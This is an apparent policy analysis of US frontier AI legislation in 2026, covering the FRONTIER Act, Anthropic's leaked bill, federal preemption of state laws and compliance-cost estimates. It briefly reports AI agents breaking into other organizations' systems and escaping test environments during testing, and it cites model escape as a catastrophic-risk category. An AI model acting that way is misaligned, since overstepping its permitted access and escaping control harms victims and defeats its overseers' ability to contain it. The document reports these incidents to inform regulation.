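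Two of the proposed duties address the summer's incidents. Developers would have to monitor their models for behavior that violates human intent and show that their safeguards work. If a model broke into another organization's protected systems during testing, the developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing. All the frontier duties would apply only to a few well-funded laboratories.

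The post is less definite about who could stop a dangerous model. It calls for shared rules on when development should slow or stop, but refers to OpenAI's June blueprint for the details of a federal framework. Under that blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, but would not "approve or block deployments", according to the text quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders therefore go further than OpenAI had asked. Lehane said the company expected to support a bill that "materially raises the safety bar" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but he didn't name a specific bill.

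OpenAI's Lehane wrote that states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acts. The same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills and Governor Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover outside assessors and auditors. OpenAI would rather have the federal government set standards for assessors, but said California could help build the system in the meantime. It had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills, and said it had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

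Lehane's post does not say what should happen to these laws afterward, but the public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June supports preempting state laws that "regulate the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework exists. That could displace more state laws than one-to-one preemption would. Suppose Congress required developers to test for cyberattack risks and report incidents. A state law that banned releasing a model with dangerous cyber capabilities would impose a different duty but address the same risk, so OpenAI's wording would seem to displace it.

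OpenAI's critics also pointed to political spending by its president, Greg Brockman. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) contrasted Lehane's work in the states with a super PAC, partly funded by Brockman, that was campaigning to preempt state laws. Members of Congress who heard both messages had reason to wonder which one OpenAI would spend more on, even though a company's president can hold his own political views.

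Lehane's call still matters for the leverage theory, because his company had opposed SB 1047 and was now asking for binding federal duties. He described the state bills as a way to "build momentum for federal action". But he said action was urgent because of the capabilities of new models, and did not complain about the cost of state laws.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, and wanted independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). In October, someone leaked a bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices.

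The draft would require large developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and model reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each company and its models. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reported that companies could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. In exchange, the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers the same three subjects.

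The two bills differ most on how the government could stop a model. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order, which the developer could then challenge in the federal courts in Washington (Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026)). Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)).

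Anthropic had its own reasons to want a judge involved. In February the administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts, and the June decision on Fable 5 had kept its most advanced models suspended for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Bullock defended the company on similar grounds. He argued that if a president disliked a particular AI company, emergency powers and rulemaking would be the easiest powers to abuse, so it might make sense to weaken both. He still thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, and that new bills should go further because political momentum had moved toward safety since July.

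Other safety advocates were much angrier. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that Anthropic was using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to preempt the most important state laws in exchange for some transparency but little enforcement. He wasn't sure the bill would be better than having no law at any level of government. His criticism seems too harsh on the disclosure duties, which would apply nationwide and come with regular outside evaluation. His argument about timing is stronger, because advocates who expected Democratic gains had little reason to give up state laws in October for less than the FRONTIER Act already offered.

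Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, wrote that preemption on AI safety should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He still thought common federal standards made sense for incident reporting and for publishing test results. The revision would make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. The draft already preserved states' child safety and whistleblower laws and the common law on liability.

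Cimino also wrote that the bill included preemption because some members of Congress have "deep reservations" about legislation that doesn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes the passage. Here a developer that said it wanted safety duties was offering preemption to win over legislators who didn't want them, the reverse of the leverage theory, in which industry offers the duties to get preemption.

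### The voluntary accord, and companies that asked for less

OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, twenty days after Lehane's post. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is not legally enforceable, so a company that dropped its auditor would owe no penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could face a fine of up to $1 million a day for some breaches.

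The accord doesn't displace state laws either, since it is neither a statute nor a regulation. But companies could cite it to argue that Congress could wait. OpenAI and Anthropic could sign it and still ask for a law without contradicting themselves. Google, Meta and xAI also signed, and none of them appears to have asked for binding federal duties that autumn. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Meta was working on its ties with Democrats before the election.

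The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July. Its absence alone is weak evidence of opposition, but its president, Matt Schruers, had responded to the White House's March framework by warning that "an overly restrictive approach" might invite legal challenges. CCIA had also fought a broad AI bill in Connecticut. After the bill passed, the group asked Governor Lamont to veto it, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lamont signed it anyway. TechNet had used his complaints about state-by-state rules to argue for preemption.

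### Two months in which little moved

Congress had a few chances to act before the new members arrived. In the Senate, members of both parties were negotiating a safety bill but disagreed over how far it should go. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered it the most likely way for Congress to act that year. In the House, the sponsors had split their June draft into 11 bills. In July, the Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, and he thought the bills could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Neither the hearing nor the vote seems to have happened by the start of December.

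Members of Congress also made other proposals. Fortune's August commentary listed the AI Risk Evaluation Act alongside the FRONTIER Act. In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another AI proposal. Beyer also helped launch a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started with more than two dozen members. None of these efforts had produced a federal frontier AI law by early December.

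OpenAI planned its own push in Congress for the weeks after the election. Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that the company would campaign more aggressively there and propose "speed limits", meaning mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems. He was also looking beyond the outgoing Congress to the 2028 presidential race.

### What the midterms changed

On November 3, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and from January 2027 they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56 to 44 Senate majority. Lau and colleagues reported that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. That figure is weak evidence of support for frontier safety rules because it combines AI with data centers, which many communities oppose for local reasons.

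Bare preemption has much worse prospects in the new Congress. Republicans would need 16 Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, up from seven in November 2025. They also lose control of reconciliation, which they used in 2025, and of the House floor, where Democratic leaders will decide which bills get a vote. Preemption could still reappear in a must-pass bill, but Democrats will lead the negotiations over its contents.

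A safety law without preemption isn't easy to pass either, because Trump could still veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would have to find at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. They could instead persuade Trump to sign, but he would probably insist on some preemption, since his March framework asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. The likely outcomes are a compromise that includes some preemption, or no federal law at all, which would leave the existing state laws in force.

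More state laws may also pass in the meantime. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah, which Republicans still control. A developer that waits for a friendlier Congress would wait at least two years, during which bare preemption is very unlikely and states can keep passing laws. The executive branch could still offer some relief from those laws through lawsuits and funding threats, but it has not yet removed any frontier law.

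Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A dispute over who writes the bill could delay it even if most Democrats agree on the substance.

### Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act

On November 19, sixteen days after the election, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act. The updated bill would change Section 9, the July bill's clause on new state obligations, to floor preemption. If it keeps the July bill's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, it would preempt California's 15-day deadline but allow a state to set a 48-hour deadline in the future.

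A floor would also settle one of the worst problems in the July text, whether "new" obligations included laws that states had already passed, because the date of a state law would no longer matter. It might not settle how state laws apply before the federal rules take effect. AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, had praised the July bill but asked, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, that state laws stay in force "until their federal replacements are ready". Under a floor, a court could still have to decide whether California's framework rule is weaker than a federal rule that Congress has enacted but that doesn't bind anyone for another year.

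Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. A company may use such systems internally for months without releasing them, so a rule that takes effect only at release would come too late. OpenAI had asked for shared measures of progress in this area, so Trahan and at least one major developer agreed that the federal government should watch it.

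The bill may lose its Republican sponsor over the change in preemption. Obernolte had not signed on as of December 1, and Trahan might go ahead without him. With 259 Democrats in the next House, she could pass a bill there without any Republicans, but she would still need at least four Republican senators and Trump's support. In a November 19 release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised that the text of the rewritten bill would follow, but she had not published it by November 29. Until she does, no one can check how the floor would work.

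The election and the rewrite have opposite effects on developers' incentives. In the first example of the inequality, a developer would accept a deal that left stricter state laws in place only if its chance of bare preemption was below 15 percent. If the election cuts that chance from 30 percent to 10, refusing costs the developer 95 and the deal costs 90, so the deal looks slightly better. However, the example assumes that state laws are expensive, and the frontier laws of 2025 and 2026 mostly are not.

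### Who decides whether a state law is "more protective"?

Before the December panel, Broadband Breakfast asked who compares the two laws. How much a floor protects the public could depend on the answer.

Suppose a state requires every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo a compliance audit every six months by a firm of its choice. Suppose also that the federal act keeps the July bill's rules, which require a yearly compliance audit for large developers, plus IVO reviews for the very largest.

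For a company with $1 billion in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending, federal law requires one audit a year and state law requires two similar ones, so the state law is more protective. A company with $8 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending would also owe the federal IVO reviews. If a judge compares the two systems as a whole, the federal one looks stricter and federal law overrides the state audit requirement. If the judge compares only the rules on compliance audits, the state requirement remains in force. The first approach would exempt the larger company from a state audit that the smaller one still has to pay for, which is hard to defend.

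If the act didn't specify who decides, the courts would. A developer could refuse the state audit and argue in its defense that federal law had displaced the requirement, and judges in different states might disagree for years. It would be faster for Congress to let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decide. But that official would work for a president who wants to remove state AI laws, and could weaken the floor just by finding that federal audits protect the public at least as well. A state attorney general would have the opposite bias. The safest fix is probably for Congress to write the test into the act, for example by stating that any state rule requiring more frequent audits survives, whatever else federal law requires.

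### Schruers, Butler and Fiefia on uniformity

At the December 1 panel, Schruers argued that industry wanted a single standard for all 50 states. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said, according to Keith. "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" On this view, a federal floor would not achieve this, because companies would still have to follow stricter state laws.

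Schruers noted that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also said that states might define AI products differently and that small companies might leave a state where compliance becomes too hard. These are real problems, but the frontier laws cause none of them. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a frontier model, and a small company is unlikely to train one. Schruers's argument is stronger as a warning about what states could do later under a federal floor, which would leave them free to adopt different audit rules. He also wanted lawmakers to settle what an AI audit measures before they require one, perhaps with help from the International Organization for Standardization. California had only just begun to build its system for auditors.

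Butler replied that his proposal, a federal law that matches the strongest state protections, could also provide consistency. Few states would have much to add to a law that strict. Leaving direct clashes to conflict preemption would also avoid most of the problem in the audit example. A court would only have to decide whether a company could obey both laws without defeating the purpose of the federal one, rather than rank them, and a company can usually commission two audits. Butler's version of uniformity is difficult for industry because it would apply the strictest state's rules everywhere.

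Fiefia wanted a different division, in which states would keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That would concede to the federal government the subject that the frontier laws regulate, including much of his own bill. A federal law that barred stricter state rules on frontier safety but left other state laws alone would fit his division fairly well. He objected to the three-year preemption clause that first appeared in the June draft, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI", but that clause covered state laws on the development of any AI model, not only the most powerful ones.

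None of the three predicted a comprehensive federal law soon. Schruers expected some movement, Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months, and Butler didn't expect a bill to be signed into law within a year.

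## Was the leverage credible? A test of each step

By December 2026 the state laws had helped produce federal bills but no federal statute. The frontier laws cost developers little, so developers may not have thought that removing them was worth accepting a federal standard. Frontier safety advocates also could not offer to remove the state laws that industry most wanted gone, so perhaps nobody could deliver the deal. Developers may also still have hoped for preemption without a federal standard, although the odds of that were probably low enough for a bargain.

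### What the frontier laws cost

Estimates of the compliance cost are scarce. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, had several language models read the RAISE Act as it stood before the 2026 amendments and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, which AEI equated with a full-time employee. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the upper figure comes to $843,000. A company must earn more than $500 million a year to count as a large developer, so even the smallest would spend less than 0.2 percent of its revenue.

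The method is shaky. In earlier work, AEI compared AI models' estimates with official ones, including for a federal agency's proposed rule on AI reporting. Officials expected first-year compliance to take 333 hours, while Claude's estimate was 1,140, Grok's 380 and ChatGPT's 280. AEI concluded that official sources underestimate costs, although ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure. But even if the New York estimate were ten times too low, the smallest large developer would spend under 2 percent of its revenue on compliance, and the biggest companies a much smaller share.

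Counting hours leaves out what the release ban in the original RAISE Act could have cost a company, but New York removed that ban.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for California's SB 53 or Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 probably adds little cost because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a developer complies with the law's rule on transparency reports if it already publishes the required information in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The cost of the Illinois audit is harder to judge because no developer has yet had to buy one. An audit would have to cost $5 million a year to reach 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

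Industry's behavior fits these low figures. Leicht wrote in autumn 2025 that the opponents of frontier regulation had "ultimately shrugged and accepted SB-53".

### CCIA's $600 billion

The largest number in the debate comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which estimates how much the federal government would save through 2035 if Congress preempted state AI laws. The estimate doesn't measure what developers pay to comply with those laws.

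Trevor Wagener, the trade group's chief economist, attributes $39 billion of the total to cheaper government contracts. He expects the government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive and that preemption would raise adoption by 20 percent. Contractors would then become 3 percent more productive, and competition would force them to pass on the savings.

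The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener takes a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and multiplies each year's gain by 17.3 percent, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects. He credits the whole gain to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to the official growth forecast while state laws stayed in force. That can't be right, and it is inconsistent with the first half of his calculation, where preemption raises adoption by only a fifth. If growth rises in proportion to adoption, using that one-fifth increase here would cut the $561 billion to about $112 billion.

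In another CCIA analysis, Wagener put the savings at up to $269 billion, with more from procurement and much less from taxes. Broadband Breakfast noted that no independent estimate supported the $600 billion figure, but S&P Global (2025) reported it as the amount a ten-year pause on state rules would save.

Wagener's count of state laws has little to do with frontier safety either. He found 1,134 AI bills and 131 enacted laws for 2025, in data last updated on July 10. California enacted the first frontier safety law in late September, so his count doesn't include any. The International Center for Law & Economics' survey of state AI bills, *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, found that most state legislative activity doesn't regulate how AI systems are built. A frontier developer may still have to follow many of these laws when it sells a product, but they don't address catastrophic risk.

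The estimate is better evidence of what CCIA's members disliked. Wagener's examples are firms that need different certified models for California and New York, and offices in different states that can't use the same tool.

### The laws states might pass next

Leicht put the resources of Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigned for preemption, at $100 million. At AEI's upper estimate and the assumed hourly rate, that would pay ten developers' New York compliance costs for more than a decade. If compliance costs were that low, the laws' opponents must have feared something other than the paperwork in SB 53.

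Some of the leverage probably came from fear of stricter frontier laws. Illinois enacted outside audits after New York had dropped them, so an idea that fails in one state can return in another. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) described Illinois as "pushing the bounds" of frontier regulation. Fiefia said at the December panel that Keith covered that legislators in Utah, which hasn't enacted a frontier law, are considering whether to make audits mandatory. Bullock wrote that the three state laws were always meant as a foundation for later ones, which would give a developer reason to worry about stricter laws in 2028.

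CCIA's written case also relied mainly on what states might do in the future. Wagener predicted that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws", until adoption slowed "to a crawl". But he was again writing about AI laws of every kind.

Future laws therefore probably mattered more than the laws in force, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Fear of stricter state laws was stronger among investors and trade groups than among the developers that frontier laws cover. OpenAI, for example, urged states in September 2026 to "raise the bar" until Congress acted. Spending on particular fights could also be modest. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry group spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025, which is close to the lower estimate of one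 developer's cost of complying with the RAISE Act.

### The odds of bare preemption

Two attempts at bare preemption failed in Congress, which suggests that p in the earlier inequality, the developer's chance of getting it, was low. Leicht thought voting for bare preemption was becoming an electoral liability, because opponents could run ads about harmed children and lost jobs.

Manifold, a prediction market site where people bet play money, provides a rough estimate. In March 2026, its market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave a 24 percent chance that Congress would preempt state AI regulation by the end of its term. The question also counted narrow preemption and laws that only penalized states for regulating, and it did not exclude preemption paired with safety duties. If the price was sensible, the chance of preemption without such duties during that Congress was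 therefore lower than 24 percent. The market was tiny, with about 2,300 units of play money traded, compared with 120,000 in Manifold's market on the first moratorium, *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*.

Bettors were no more hopeful about safety legislation. MEXC's *Polymarket traders bet 13% on US AI safety bill by 2027* reports that traders on Polymarket, a real-money market, gave a federal AI safety law a 13 percent chance, with about $99,000 traded. The deadline is unclear because the headline says "by 2027" and the article says before the end of 2027. Together, the two markets suggest that traders thought Congress would most likely do nothing, which would leave developers with existing state laws.

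A p of 0.24 is low enough for a bargain if state laws are expensive. In the first made-up example, state laws cost the developer 100 and the federal floor costs 60. Refusing the floor would cost 81, so the developer would accept it. In the later example, one set of documents satisfies three states, their laws cost only 17 in total, and refusing would cost about 18. The developer would accept a federal copy of SB 53 at 12, but it would reject a stronger statute at 25 whatever the value of p. The theory therefore required defeating preemption in Congress, but that alone could not produce strong federal duties.

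Executive pressure mostly affected the consequences states could expect for passing future AI laws. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* lists direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah among the administration's main tactics.

The effect was uneven even in Republican states. Fortune (2026) reported in June that some of them had held back. Utah let its frontier bill die under White House pressure, but it joined Connecticut and Washington in requiring developers to embed data that shows whether AI created or altered a photo or video. Developers could therefore hope for fewer new state laws, but they had little reason to expect an end to state regulation.

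### Was anyone able to trade state power away?

Congress could legally have made the deal without asking anyone in Sacramento, but the votes depended on a coalition whose members wanted different things.

Leicht argued that that coalition was good at stopping preemption but bad at negotiating it. Child safety groups and labor unions readily opposed a ten-year moratorium because it threatened everyone's preferred laws at once. But he doubted these groups would fight for frontier provisions if negotiators had to cut them to save the rest of a bill.

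The response to the June 2026 draft supports much of this. Two weeks after its release, a group of organizations urged congressional leaders to reject it in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They approved of some of the draft's contents, including transparency from the largest developers, but wrote that Congress could do those things "on their own merits, whenever it likes". These groups saw nothing to trade because they didn't accept that safety duties required a concession in return. Their position is reasonable in principle but less convincing as a prediction, because Congress had rarely passed any AI safety duty on its merits.

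State legislators objected too. Broadband Breakfast reports that on June 16, 203 of them from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the three-year preemption clause. They warned that industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court against state laws. Pluribus News had earlier quoted Kristen Gonzalez, a New York state senator, describing a mandate to use "our power that we protected as states". She also hoped that state ideas would become federal legislation, but legislators who had just defended that power were unlikely to give it up in exchange for a bill written by others.

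The draft's sponsors were not in a strong position to overrule these objections. Bullock described Obernolte and Trahan as relatively junior members who did not appear to have their party leaders' backing. Trahan could agree to terms with Obernolte, but she couldn't win over House Democrats, whose own AI commission rejected the draft the day it appeared. In a November 2025 article for LawAI, Bullock had already doubted that anyone could find terms acceptable to industry and all the other groups involved.

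One-to-one preemption partly solves this problem. If a bill displaces only state laws on catastrophic risk, child safety groups and unions have less to lose. Bullock expected child safety advocates to support such a bill or stay neutral if its limits were clear. Frontier safety advocates would then be trading away laws that they themselves had campaigned for.

But industry has the least reason to make concessions to preempt those laws. One-to-one preemption gives nothing to an investor or trade group that wants relief from state rules on hiring software, pricing, chatbots and deepfakes, and it saves the developer perhaps a few employees' time. Leicht recognized this when he proposed broad preemption in return for narrow, strong safety rules. His version offered industry something valuable, but much of it was politically up to other groups to concede. The most serious weakness in the theory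 seems to be that frontier safety advocates could deliver only a small concession, while industry wanted a large one, and the demanding federal duties made sense only in exchange for the large one.

Secrecy didn't solve the problem. Leicht had advised starting talks privately and never requiring groups such as Andreessen Horowitz to endorse a deal in public. They could object mildly and quietly tell congressional offices that they would not fight it. But when Anthropic's privately circulated draft bill leaked in 2026, the anger came from frontier safety advocates themselves, even though the bill preserved state child safety laws.

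### An industry that wanted different things

The AI companies were no easier to organize. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted binding federal duties, while Google, Meta and xAI had apparently endorsed only the voluntary accord.

Some groups that supported preemption wanted Congress to suspend certain state AI laws before it had written a federal framework. In Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), a coalition asked Congress in January to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed". As with the 2025 moratorium, suspending state laws first would have weakened industry's reason to help write the framework. Congress could extend the suspension, or let it lapse and reopen the same dispute.

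Investors' interests differ from those of developers that already write safety frameworks. An investment firm with stakes in many AI companies has more to fear from state laws on particular products, and gains little from requiring the biggest laboratories to hire auditors. CCIA's members include companies that use AI as well as companies that train it.

Political spending was split the same way. Leicht reported that a super PAC favoring AI safety had formed, with Anthropic involved, to oppose Leading the Future, and that the two had about $150 million committed between them. He thought the rivalry had already backfired on the accelerationists, his term for the camp opposed to most AI regulation. Leading the Future made Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, its first target, which gave him national publicity and, Leicht thought, quite plausibly guaranteed that the governor would sign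 the act.

That fight made holding out harder, as the theory requires, but it also made a deal harder to trust. Leicht noted that Leading the Future had begun to acknowledge the need for a federal framework but had not proposed any language for one. Congressional offices had no single group to ask what industry would accept. Even if OpenAI had promised to accept licensed auditors, its president's super PAC could still have campaigned against a member of Congress who voted for them.

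### What produced the 2026 bills

State pressure is one of several possible explanations for the federal bills, and the order of events rules out some of the others for particular provisions.

| Possible cause | Whether a bill existed | Safety provisions | Preemption clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws and bills | Gave Republicans something to seek relief from | Supplied definitions, framework duties and incident rules | Explain why there was a clause |
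| Mythos, April 2026 | Trahan's stated reason for joining | Probably the cyber provisions; possibly the emergency powers | Little visible effect |
| Fable 5 order, June 2026 | Too late for the June draft | Probably the limits on other officials' power to stop a model | Little visible effect |
| Agent incidents, from July 2026 | Gave sponsors a new argument | OpenAI's proposed duties; perhaps the wider reporting in Trahan's rewrite | Little visible effect |
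| November 2026 election | Made a bill without Obernolte more realistic | Unclear | The likeliest reason for the change to a floor |

Some lawmakers wanted preemption before Mythos. In March 2026 Sen. Blackburn released a draft that would have preempted state laws on catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review. The draft also included protections for children and consumers. MultiState described it as the first legislative text for a federal AI framework that Congress could consider. Obernolte had also been looking for a Democratic partner before April. When he and Trahan released their own draft, they cited the need for uniformity as one reason in their op-ed, according to DLA Piper's summary.

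Obernolte found a Democratic partner, Trahan, only after Mythos. If pressure from state laws had been enough, he might have found one in the winter, when SB 53 was already in force and the RAISE Act had been signed. Trahan's explanation that she was responding to a dangerous model deserves some caution, because a Massachusetts Democrat facing advertisements against a ban on state AI laws would rather give that reason than say she was helping companies escape regulation. But the timing supports her, and the White House also changed its tone on AI risk that spring.

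The June draft's wording is stronger evidence of the states' influence. It borrows from SB 53, which supports Bullock's description of the state laws as "extremely influential". But congressional staff can copy a law that puts no pressure on anyone, and the provisions that would have burdened developers most, the emergency orders and the IVO reviews, had no counterpart in the state laws.

The preemption clause changed with the politics. It covered all model development in June, three subjects in July after the coalition's protests, and only weaker state laws in November after Democrats won both chambers. The summer's incidents may explain the wider incident reporting that Lau and colleagues described in the November rewrite. But they don't explain why the federal standard became a minimum that states could exceed, since an agent escaping its test environment supports a single national rule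 as much as it supports letting states go further. Trahan is not known to have said that the election changed her mind, so the link between the election and that change rests on timing alone.

### Bullock's evidence and Leicht's objection

The strongest published evidence that the leverage worked is Bullock's account of the June draft, although he was not defending the theory. He describes a compromise in which both sponsors gave up something they cared about. Obernolte had supported a moratorium that, in Bullock's words, would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing", but a year later he sponsored a draft with licensed auditors, mandatory reporting and a federal agency with power to write rules. Trahan, who had long wanted more oversight of AI, accepted broad preemption. The theory predicts this exchange once preemption alone has failed. Mythos may explain why Trahan negotiated,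 but Obernolte needed a Democrat because Republicans had been unable to override state laws alone.

Leicht, on the other side, wrote in November 2025, when SB 53 had been law for two months, that Congress was "not sufficiently motivated" to act on preemption if the alternative was the "cozy status quo" of state legislation. He thought the White House leaked its draft executive order to create the urgency that the state laws had not. If he was right, the third step of the theory was weaker than its supporters assumed. Companies did ask Congress for relief, but state law was not hurting them enough to make Congress hurry, and the opponents of preemption could wait.

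Leicht also thought that waiting would not get safety advocates a frontier law. In arguing for a deal, he wrote that neither warning shots nor movement-building would be enough. Events in 2026 partly contradicted him. Mythos and the agent incidents were warning shots, and they moved Trahan, OpenAI and some administration officials toward federal duties on frontier developers. The terms on paper also improved for the safety side between June and November, although he had expected delay to weaken its position.

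But Leicht was asking whether those changes would become law, and his argument has held up better on that question. Trahan's improved terms were still in an unpublished bill that Trump could veto. Anyone who had turned down a weaker deal in 2025 to wait for better terms still had only the state laws.
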